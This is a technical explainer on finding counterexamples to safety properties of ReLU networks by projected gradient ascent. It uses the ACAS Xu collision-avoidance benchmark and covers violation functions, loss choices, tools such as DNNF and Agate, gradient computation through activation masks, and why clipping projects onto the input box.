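# Projected gradient ascent for finding counterexamples to safety properties of ReLU networks

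## What is a safety property of a ReLU network, and what refutes it?

A safety property of a neural network is the claim that no allowed input leads to an unacceptable output, where the allowed inputs and unacceptable outputs are specified in advance. A single allowed input that leads to an unacceptable output refutes it. Projected gradient ascent searches for such an input. It starts from an allowed point, computes the direction in which a small change moves the output fastest towards an unacceptable one, and takes a step that way. It then moves the new point back among the allowed inputs if the step went outside them, and repeats. The literature mostly calls the method PGD, for projected gradient descent, because climbing a function is the same as descending on its negative.

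The standard test networks have only a few hundred neurons, far fewer than a language model. But their designers meant them to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding, so even a rare bad output could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

### Layers, box and unsafe set

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, which together make an affine map. Each hidden layer then replaces every negative result with zero. That last operation, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For an input $x$ and a network of $L$ layers:

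$$z^{(0)} = x$$

$$z^{(i)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, L-1$$

$$f(x) = W^{(L)} z^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$$

The maximum applies to each coordinate separately. Papers differ on whether the output layer has a ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name, puts a ReLU on every layer, including the output. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) leaves the output affine. This convention is more common and safer to assume when reading a formula, because many safety properties compare scores and a final ReLU would make all negative scores tie at zero.

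A hidden neuron is active when the input to its ReLU is positive. Inputs that activate the same neurons form a linear region, on which the network computes a single affine function. The network's output is continuous across regions, but its slope can change abruptly where they meet.

The input box $B$ contains every input whose coordinates respect given bounds, $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$. The unsafe set $U$ is a set of outputs, usually described by linear inequalities. With these two, the safety property reads

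$$\text{for every } x \in B: \quad f(x) \notin U$$

and a counterexample is a point $x^* \in B$ with $f(x^*) \in U$. The survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, puts the same thing the other way round, with a set of acceptable outputs that every allowed input must reach. Their allowed inputs can also form any polytope, meaning any region with flat sides. A box is the easy case for a gradient search, because a stray point can return to it one coordinate at a time.

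The running example in Katz and colleagues' paper is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output equals the input. Take that interval as the box and the outputs from 0.5 to 1 as the unsafe set. The safety property is then that no input in the box produces an output in the unsafe set, and the input 0.5 refutes it. This counterexample can be found by inspection, but that isn't practical for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

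### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions and speeds of its own aircraft (the "ownship") and a nearby intruder to advise the ownship whether to turn. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it onto certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to replace the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

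Seven quantities describe an encounter. The design allows five values for the previous advisory and nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and it uses a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. The other five quantities are the inputs to every network. Each network outputs scores for five advisories: clear-of-conflict (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total.

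Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, clear-of-conflict never has the lowest score. Its box is:

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading relative to ownship (radians) | 3.10 | π |
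| Speed of ownship (feet per second) | 980 | 1,200 |
| Speed of intruder (feet per second) | 960 | 1,200 |

The property sets only lower bounds in the last three rows. The upper bound on heading is π, the largest value the angle can take, and the upper bound of 1,200 feet per second is the top of the speed range in property 7, which covers nearly the whole input space. Within this box the two aircraft close at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart, and "clear of conflict", which means carry on, would be a very bad answer. The unsafe set contains the outputs in which the clear-of-conflict score is no higher than any of the other four, so a counterexample has to satisfy four inequalities at once.

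Property 3 covers 42 of the 45 networks. It excludes the three used when the previous advisory was clear-of-conflict and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away, presumably because carrying on can be right when the aircraft are at safely different heights.

The full list, with what Reluplex established in 2017:

| Property | Claim | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: clear-of-conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proof for 41, timeout on 4 |
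| 2 | Same box: clear-of-conflict never has the highest score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexample for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: clear-of-conflict never has the lowest score | 42 | Proof for all |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, slower and moving away: the same | 42 | Proof for all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proof |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear-of-conflict | 1 | Proof |
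| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear-of-conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9 | Intruder near after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proof |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear-of-conflict | 1 | Proof |

That makes 171 pairs of a network and a property, with 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The set is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 186 pairs, because later work checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. This version has a time limit of 116 seconds per pair, whereas some pairs took days in the original experiments.

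The two rows with counterexamples had different outcomes. The counterexample to property 8 was a point where the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to replace, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank clear-of-conflict last even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample shows that the network violates the property as written, but the property may need correcting instead of the network.

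### Local robustness is a safety property too

Much of the research on neural network verification concerns images. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a cat, so researchers ask instead whether a classifier keeps its answer when a given picture changes slightly. A network is locally robust at an input $x_0$, for a distance $\delta$, if every input within $\delta$ of $x_0$ gets the same class as $x_0$. When "within $\delta$" means that no single coordinate changes by more than $\delta$ (the L-infinity norm), the allowed inputs form a box centred at $x_0$, $x_{0,i} - \delta \le x_i \le x_{0,i} + \delta$. Local robustness is a safety property whose unsafe set contains the outputs in which some other class scores at least as well as the original one. An adversarial example, as image researchers call it, is a counterexample to this property.

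Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks, at five arbitrary points and five values of $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ gives a larger box around the point, which contains every counterexample in the smaller boxes but also more inputs for a proof to cover. At the first point, they found counterexamples for $\delta$ of 0.05 and above and proved that there were none at 0.025. At the fifth point, there were none even at 0.1, but proving this took about four hours, compared with 6 seconds at 0.01.

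The box need not be a cube around one input. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems in the 2026 competition in which a language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a network classifies that vector. The box in these problems is the smallest one that contains the vectors of many rewordings of the same sentence.

### One evaluation against a whole box

Falsification means refuting a property by finding a counterexample. Verification means deciding whether the property holds, and proving it if it does. One counterexample is enough to refute a property, but a proof must cover every input the property applies to.

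To confirm a counterexample, one checks that it lies in the box, runs the network on it once and checks that the output is in the unsafe set. This takes very little computation for an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 parameters. A counterexample found by guessing is as valid as one found by a solver, though rounding errors complicate the check slightly when the output is very close to the boundary of the unsafe set.

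A proof has to cover all of the infinitely many points in the box, which testing cannot do. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously. Even a grid with 100 values for each of the five inputs, ten billion points in all, would leave gaps that could contain a counterexample.

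Verifiers for ReLU networks get around this by exploiting the linear regions. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are active, the problem becomes a set of linear constraints, and standard algorithms can decide whether any point satisfies them. But three hundred neurons, each either active or inactive, allow $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the others settled the rest. The 41 proofs of property 1 still took more than four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm escapes such growth in the worst case. Finding a counterexample can also be hard, even though checking one is easy.

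A verifier checks whether any input in the box has an output in the unsafe set. The verdict *sat* (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, so the property fails. *Unsat* means that none exists, so the property holds.

The competition's rules reflect the imbalance. When two tools disagree about a problem, the tool that claims a violation must prove it, because the organisers can check that claim by running the network on the submitted input. They have no comparable test for *unsat*, and Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs of it as a longer-term goal. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

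It therefore makes sense to start with a quick search for counterexamples. If the search finds one, the property is false and no proof is possible. Otherwise, the verifier has lost only a little time before starting the slower work of proving the property. Leaving the counterexamples to the proof procedure can be slow. Reluplex took about 11 hours to find the one for property 8, and on average about 39 minutes for each of the 35 for property 2. Several of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe include a quick search. SuperSimple, a minimal verifier meant as a baseline, runs PGD before trying to prove the property. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, begins by running the network on a fixed number of samples. Agate, an early-stage tool, runs a simple attack and a proof procedure in parallel.

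PGD began as a way to fool image classifiers. An earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, shifting every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). The basic iterative method repeats this with smaller steps, and *AuxBlocks* (2019) credits Madry and colleagues with pointing out that this is essentially projected gradient descent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) credits the PGD attack to their 2018 paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from many random points near real images and found that the runs ended in similar local maxima. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they argued from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would be stronger. Their evidence came from image classifiers and small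 boxes around images, so it does not automatically carry over to a box like that of property 7. Verification researchers still adopted the attack, and they now also use it to remove easy problems. The designers of one image benchmark in the 2026 competition dropped every image for which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found a counterexample. For an image classifier, the search can climb the training loss, but property 3 is given as four inequalities, which must first be combined into a single violation function, $g$, that is positive exactly when the property fails.

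## How is a safety property turned into one function to maximise?

Each inequality that defines the unsafe set contributes one number to the violation function $g$. If there are several inequalities, $g$ combines their numbers with a minimum or a maximum.

### Margins, minima and maxima

The ACAS Xu scores $y_1$ to $y_5$ are for clear-of-conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the option with the lowest score is chosen. One of the extra ACAS Xu properties in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) is that strong right always scores below clear-of-conflict. This property fails when $y_5$ exceeds $y_1$, so the function to maximise is the difference $g = y_5 - y_1$, called a margin. Similarly, for any single linear inequality $c^\top y \ge b$ that defines the unsafe outputs, the function is $g(x) = c^\top f(x) - b$.

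Property 3, that clear-of-conflict never has the lowest score, needs four margins. A counterexample must put $y_1$ below every other score at once, and the smallest of several numbers is positive only when they all are. So

$$g(x) = \min_{j = 2,\dots,5} (y_j - y_1) = \min(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5) - y_1$$

*SpecRepair* (2021) writes the property as $y_1 > \min_{j \neq 1} y_j$, which states the same comparison as a condition for safety. A tie gives $g = 0$ and violates this version of the property because the inequality is strict.

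Suppose the five scores at some input are 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 (invented numbers). The margins are −0.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2, so $g = -0.4$. Clear-of-conflict already has a lower (better) score than weak right and strong right, but its score is still higher than those of the two left turns.

Local robustness needs a maximum instead. A classifier that picks the highest score $z_i$ gets an image of class $c$ wrong as soon as any one rival overtakes $c$, so $g = \max_{i \neq c} z_i - z_c$. Image researchers call this the margin loss, or the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. In general, an unsafe set that needs several inequalities together gives a minimum, and a union of unsafe sets gives a maximum. Some properties need both. Property 7 fails if strong left beats all three milder advisories or if strong right does, which is a maximum of two minima:

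| ACAS Xu property | Unsafe outputs | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear-of-conflict scores above 1,500 | $y_1 - 1500$ |
| 2 | Clear-of-conflict has the highest score | $y_1 - \max(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5)$ |
| 3 and 4 | Clear-of-conflict has the lowest score | $\min(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5) - y_1$ |
| 5 | Some advisory beats strong right | $y_5 - \min(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4)$ |
| 7 | A strong turn has the lowest score | $\min(y_1, y_2, y_3) - \min(y_4, y_5)$ |
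| 8 | Neither clear-of-conflict nor weak left has the lowest score | $\min(y_1, y_2) - \min(y_3, y_4, y_5)$ |

Verification papers usually flip the sign and minimise. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) adds layers to the network until it has one output, which is negative at a counterexample. An affine layer computes each margin, and max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, handle the "and" and "or". Any Boolean formula over linear inequalities fits this form, as Ehlers had already noted in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). For three classes with true class 0, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses $\min\{y_0 - y_1,\, y_0 - y_2\}$, which is $-g$ for the margin loss. "And" and "or" swap roles between the two conventions, because one describes the safe outputs and the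 other the unsafe ones, so they are easy to mix up. The competition's file format avoids this by describing the counterexamples directly, as an "or" of "and"s, so a tool can read off the maximum and the minima without conversion.

### What the gradient follows

At most inputs, exactly one margin is the smallest, and the gradient of $g$ is the gradient of that margin. The other margins do not affect the next step, even if the step makes them much worse. When two margins tie for smallest, the gradient is undefined, and software typically uses the gradient of one of them.

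This can make the search alternate. Take a toy problem with two inputs, $u$ between −1 and 1 and $v$ between 0 and 1.2, and two margins that must both be positive:

$$a = v - 1 + 3u, \qquad b = v - 1 - 3u$$

Counterexamples exist around $u = 0$ once $v$ passes 1. Suppose the search starts at $u = 0.15$, $v = 0$, and each step is 0.1 times the gradient. Margin $b$ is smaller at the start, and its gradient $(-3, 1)$ moves the search to $u = -0.15$, $v = 0.1$. Margin $a$ is smaller there, so the next step returns to $u = 0.15$. Each step crosses the ridge at $u = 0$ and adds 0.1 to $v$. After 12 steps $v$ reaches its bound, and the search keeps alternating between $u = 0.15$ and $u = -0.15$, where $g = -0.25$, although $g = 0.2$ at $u = 0$. With steps a tenth as long, the search ends up within 0.03 of $u = 0$ and finds a counterexample.

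Taking a maximum causes a different problem, because the gradient follows the rival class with the highest score, even if that class cannot outscore the true class anywhere in the box. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input variable and three classes with linear scores. Class 2 outscores the true class near the left end of the interval. Class 1 comes closer to the true class's score towards the right end but never exceeds it. A run that starts in the right half follows class 1 and ends at a correctly classified input, so a single random start fails half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 75%. In a more extreme version, that probability is only 25%.

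The difference arises because a minimum of margins is concave on a linear region, so any local maximum there is the highest point in the region, and short enough steps reach it. A maximum of margins is convex and can have separate local maxima in different corners of the box. For Property 3, the main risk within a region is therefore slow zigzagging, while for robustness properties the search can end at the wrong local maximum even when the whole network is linear.

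### One run per wrong class

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, removes the maximum from the loss by running PGD once for each wrong class $t$ to maximise $z_t - z_c$. On a linear network this function is linear, so any local maximum over the box is also a global one. With $C$ classes, $C - 1$ runs are therefore certain to find the worst input in the box. The margin loss has no such guarantee. Across a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input, two runs of ordinary PGD found a misclassified input in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. All the failures were in cases where only one wrong class was reachable, for which the success rate was 92.39%.

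Real networks are only roughly linear within a small box, and some much less so than others. Gowal and colleagues gave both methods the same number of gradient evaluations on networks trained to resist attacks. The figures are the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
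| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Madry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 53.70 | 53.07 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), Madry and colleagues | 88.21 | 88.43 |

The gaps are small, and on MNIST the order reverses. The MNIST network is far from linear around its images, and Gowal and colleagues conclude that using many restarts matters more there than the choice of loss. They also construct cases where the margin loss works better. When there are many classes, targeting only the few highest-scoring rival classes can save time.

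The search can be split into separate runs in the same way for any union of unsafe sets. Property 5 needs four runs, one for each advisory that might score better than strong right, and property 7 needs two. Property 3 can't be split, because a counterexample must satisfy all four of its inequalities at the same input. Four separate runs might each satisfy one inequality without finding a counterexample.

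### Cross-entropy and its vanishing gradient

Many attacks on image classifiers climb the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It is minus the logarithm of the probability $p_c$ that the network gives the true class, and in terms of the margins it reads

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_c = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq c} e^{z_i - z_c}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy loss is a smoothed version of $\max(0, g)$, where $g$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. With ten classes, a loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ means the classifier is wrong, and a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means it is right. Between these values, the search also has to check $g$.

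The more serious trouble is numerical. The gradient is a weighted sum of the margins' gradients:

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq c} p_i \, \nabla (z_i - z_c)$$

When the network is very confident, every $p_i$ in this sum is close to zero and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. The search then can't move, so the network looks robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network. They divided its scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which changes none of its decisions, and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. With the original scores, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the scores alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

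*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to rounding and to underflow, where a number becomes too small for the computer to store. Both depend on the gap between the two highest scores, so the paper's method divides the scores by that gap and multiplies them by a constant derived to keep the error small. In the paper's own tests on three image datasets, this method beat both plain cross-entropy and the margin loss.

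The gradient of the margin loss contains no probabilities, so it doesn't shrink when the network is confident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence that PGD beat 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. It attributes the gap to gradient size, which varies by several orders of magnitude for cross-entropy but usually by at most one order for the margin loss. Rescaling each gradient before stepping removes that difference, but it can't recover a gradient that has become zero.

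The margin loss also does better than cross-entropy on average. Across 43 image networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD in Croce and Hein's tests left 54.84% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the margin by the gap between the first and third highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. It left 50.47% correctly classified, but had fewer bad failures. On individual networks, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than this ratio and never more than 5% better. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but not on every network. Switching between cross-entropy and another loss during a run lowered accuracy by a further 1 to 1.4 percentage points. The margin is the natural first choice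 for a safety property, since its sign also shows when the search can stop.

### Smooth minima and sums

For properties like property 3, the usual worry is the zigzag, and a smooth minimum can reduce it. For margins $m_1, \dots, m_k$ it is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\beta m_j}$$

The soft minimum's gradient is a weighted average of the margins' gradients, with the most weight on the smallest margin. For $k$ margins, its value is below the true minimum by at most $\log k / \beta$, so a positive value always means a real violation. With four margins and $\beta = 10$, the gap is at most 0.14. A larger $\beta$ brings the function closer to the true minimum, but the ascent starts to zigzag again.

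Researchers who train networks to obey logical rules have studied the same choice. They want the value of an "and" to rise whenever any one of its parts improves, a property called "shadow-lifting". *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that no logic that defines "and" as a minimum or maximum has this property. DL2, one of the logics in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), adds the parts up and so has it trivially. In the training experiments of *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), logics without shadow-lifting consistently did worse, although the range of values that each logic uses may explain part of the difference. These results are only indirect evidence about counterexample search, which changes the network's input, not its weights.

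A plain sum of margins is unreliable as a violation function because a large positive margin can outweigh a negative one. In the example with invented scores, the margins add up to −0.1. Raising the weak-right score from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the sum positive, but the margins between clear-of-conflict and both left turns are still negative. The sum must therefore include only the inequalities that fail.

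### DNNF and Agate

DNNF, a tool by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, uses such a sum. Its purpose is to let people run existing attacks, which only understand robustness, on other safety properties without modifying them. It builds the property into the network:

1. It negates the property and writes the result as an "or" of "and"s. Each "and" becomes a separate problem, and a counterexample to any of them refutes the original property.
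2. It rewrites every inequality in the problem as "a linear expression is at most a constant". For a strict inequality, it lowers the constant to the next number that the computer can represent.
3. It puts an affine layer in front of the network that maps the unit cube, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, onto the input box. For property 3, a first coordinate of $t$ becomes a distance of $1500 + 300t$ feet.
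4. It passes a copy of the input to the end of the network, so that inequalities can involve inputs as well as outputs.
5. It adds a ReLU layer with one neuron per inequality, which outputs zero if the inequality holds and the size of the shortfall if it fails.
6. It adds two final outputs. The first is the sum $S$ of those neurons and the second is always zero.

The new network is a classifier with two classes, "no violation" when $S$ is positive and "violation" when $S$ is zero. The original property holds exactly when all the new classifiers output "no violation" on the whole unit cube, which is a robustness property. Property 3 gives one problem, with $S = \sum_{j=2}^{5} \max(0,\, y_1 - y_j)$. The invented scores give $S = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, and the terms for both left turns contribute to the gradient. If only one inequality still fails, the gradient depends only on that inequality's term,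 as it would with the minimum.

Two drawbacks follow from the construction's formulas. $S$ stops decreasing at zero, so the search gains nothing by going deeper into the unsafe set, and its counterexamples may lie very close to the boundary. The gradient can also vanish again if an attack maximises cross-entropy on the two outputs, because in single precision the probability of "no violation" rounds to 1 once $S$ exceeds about 17.

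Shriver and colleagues illustrate the method with DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from a 200-by-200-pixel camera image. The property requires the steering angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead if the predicted probability of a collision is at most 0.1. The network can violate this by steering too far left or right, so DNNF produces two problems, one for each direction. In an example run from the tool's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *dnnf* page, PGD finds a counterexample in 0.69 seconds, and the whole run takes 2.3 seconds.

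The main experiments compared five attacks with default settings (L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and PGD) and a random tester, TensorFuzz, with the verifiers Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify. Each job had a one-hour limit. PGD restarted from new random points until it succeeded or time ran out, while the other attacks ran only once, so the comparison favours PGD.

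The ACAS Xu benchmark had 37 problems after excluding those known to have no counterexample. The verifiers performed best on these small networks, but the attacks and TensorFuzz found 3 violations that the verifiers missed. TensorFuzz did better on this benchmark than any gradient attack. Random testing can cover ACAS Xu's five inputs reasonably well, but it found no violations on the next benchmark, which had 100 problems on two self-driving-car networks with 30,000 inputs. The attacks found 82 violations on that benchmark, including all 33 that the verifiers found. The basic iterative method found 74 and PGD found 73. The larger network has 82,669 neurons, eight times as many as the smaller one, but the median time to find a violation was only slightly longer, at 20.7 seconds compared with 20.2.

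PGD and the basic iterative method found counterexamples to all ten properties of DroNet, which has more than 475,000 neurons, while the verifiers couldn't handle the network's structure. The last benchmark tested whether two image classifiers always agree. PGD found the most violations there, but three of the other methods each found at least one that no other method did. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running several attacks side by side. They didn't vary the loss, so their results support the reduction as a whole more than the choice of a sum.

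According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate, Shriver's entry in the 2026 competition, transforms the network and property much as DNNF does but combines all the subproblems into a single model. One way to do this is to output the smallest of the sums $S$, which is zero when the input solves any subproblem. A classifier with 200 classes would then need one model instead of 199. This would have the same weakness as the maximum, because the gradient would follow the subproblem with the smallest sum even if that subproblem has no solution. Agate finished 13th of 13, but a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted, so the ranking is weak evidence about the merged model.

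## How does projected gradient ascent work, step by step?

Once a property has a violation function $g$, the search for a counterexample is a short loop. It needs the bounds $l$ and $u$ of the box, a starting point $x$ inside it, a step size $\alpha$ and a maximum number of steps $T$:

```
repeat T times:
    if g(x) > 0: return x as a counterexample
    v ← gradient of g at x
    x ← x + α·v
    for each coordinate i: x_i ← min(max(x_i, l_i), u_i)
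if g(x) > 0: return x as a counterexample
return "none found"
```

The last line of the loop is the clipping. The result "none found" proves nothing about the property, because another start might have succeeded.

The test $g(x) > 0$ takes very little extra computation, since computing the gradient at $x$ already involves running the network there. The test belongs inside the loop because a step can lower $g$. The gradient only describes $g$ close to $x$, and a long step may land where the slope is different. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same update to maximise the output of ReLU networks over a box, and its algorithm records the best point so far.

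Verifiers that use the opposite sign run the same loop but minimise the objective. Charon, a verifier described in *Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019), uses PGD to minimise the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. It reports a counterexample if the margin at the final point is zero or negative, so a tie counts as a violation. If the margin is positive, Charon uses the final point to help choose how to attempt a proof.

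### The gradient as a product of weights and masks

For a given input $x$, let $D^{(i)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in hidden layer $i$ and a 0 for every inactive one. This is the layer's activation mask. Multiplying by it has the same effect as the ReLU, so

$$z^{(i)} = D^{(i)}\left(W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right)$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$f(x) = W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}\, x + \text{constant}$$

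where the constant collects all the bias terms. If no neuron's input is exactly zero, a small enough change to $x$ leaves every mask as it was. The matrix in front of $x$ is then the derivative of $f$. For a single margin $g(x) = c^\top f(x) - b$, the gradient is

$$\nabla g(x) = W^{(1)\top} D^{(1)}\, W^{(2)\top} D^{(2)} \cdots D^{(L-1)}\, W^{(L)\top} c$$

When $g$ is a minimum or maximum of several margins, $c$ belongs to whichever margin sets the value of $g$ at $x$.

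The order of multiplication affects speed. Software uses backpropagation, which starts at the right-hand end, with $c$, and works back towards the input, so every multiplication is a matrix times a single vector. The teaching code in Liu and colleagues' survey starts from the input instead and carries a matrix with one column per input. That matrix has only five columns for ACAS Xu, but it would have 30,000 for the self-driving networks on which Shriver and colleagues tested DNNF.

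The masks and the gradient are the same at every point of a linear region. Tong and colleagues plot a run on a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons. The run begins with ten steps in the same direction, all within one region. Later it zigzags between regions, and one of those steps lowers the output.

Because its gradient is constant within each linear region, a ReLU network can be as steep right next to a local maximum as it is far away. The steps therefore don't shorten automatically near a maximum, as they would on a smooth hill that flattens towards the top, and the size of the gradient doesn't show how close the maximum is. Tong and colleagues instead judge progress by how much the output improves. A zero gradient isn't a reliable sign of a maximum either. If every neuron in some layer is inactive, that layer's mask is all zeros, which makes the whole gradient zero wherever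 the point lies.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The box is $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ and the output is

$$y = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 0.5$$

The property is that $y$ is at most 0 throughout the box, so $g = y$. Both hidden neurons have the weights $(1, 1)$, and their output weights are 6 and −1. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two entries of the mask, the product of matrices comes to

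$$\nabla g = (6 d_1 - d_2)\,(1, 1)$$

The second neuron is active everywhere in the box except at $(0,0)$. The first is active only where $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5. The gradient is therefore $(5, 5)$ above the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$ and $(-1, -1)$ below it.

### When a neuron's input is exactly zero

The ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, slope 1 for positive inputs, and no defined slope at zero, where software must still return a value. According to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021), TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all return 0, and JAX's documentation states this convention.

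PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* gives a general rule that leads to the same answer. At a kink in a convex function, PyTorch uses the subgradient with the smallest norm. A subgradient is the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For the ReLU at zero, every slope between 0 and 1 qualifies, and the smallest is 0. The documentation justifies the rule on the grounds that it gives the direction of steepest descent, which makes sense for training, where the aim is to reduce a loss. A search for counterexamples tries to increase its objective instead, and raising a ReLU's input above zero does increase its output, even though the gradient PyTorch uses at zero is 0.

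In the two-neuron network, the point $(0.75, 0.75)$ lies on the line where the first neuron switches on. There, $y = -2$, the lowest value in the box. With a slope of 0 at the kink, the gradient is $(-1, -1)$ and the search moves toward $(0,0)$, where there is no counterexample. With a slope of 1, the gradient would be $(5, 5)$, and one step of size 0.1 would lead to a counterexample at $(1,1)$.

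The convention can even give a wrong slope where the function has no kink. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software returns $0$ at $x = 0$.

In exact arithmetic, a search almost never lands on a point where some neuron's input is zero, because such points usually fill no volume. Rounding makes this more common. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and checked whether choosing 0 or 1 as the ReLU's derivative at zero changed the gradient anywhere in the MNIST data. It did for 40% of the sets in 32-bit arithmetic and for none in 64-bit arithmetic. Each check covered tens of thousands of images, so the chance at any single point of a search is far smaller. The risk is higher at corners of the box, because clipping sends many runs to exactly the same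 corner, and a corner with round coordinates such as $(0,0)$ may well make a neuron's input exactly zero.

### Why clipping gives the nearest point of the box

The "projected" in the method's name refers to the return to the nearest allowed point. For a box, clipping does this exactly. Let $p$ be a point that may lie outside the box. The squared distance from $p$ to a point $x$ in the box is

$$\lVert x - p \rVert^2 = \sum_i (x_i - p_i)^2$$

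Each term involves one coordinate, and the bounds on that coordinate don't depend on the others. The sum is therefore smallest when each term is as small as its own bounds allow:

- If $l_i \le p_i \le u_i$, the choice $x_i = p_i$ makes the term zero.
- If $p_i > u_i$, every allowed $x_i$ is at least $p_i - u_i$ away, and only $x_i = u_i$ is that close.
- If $p_i < l_i$, the same argument gives $x_i = l_i$.

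These are the values that clipping assigns. Each choice is the only best one, so the nearest point is unique.

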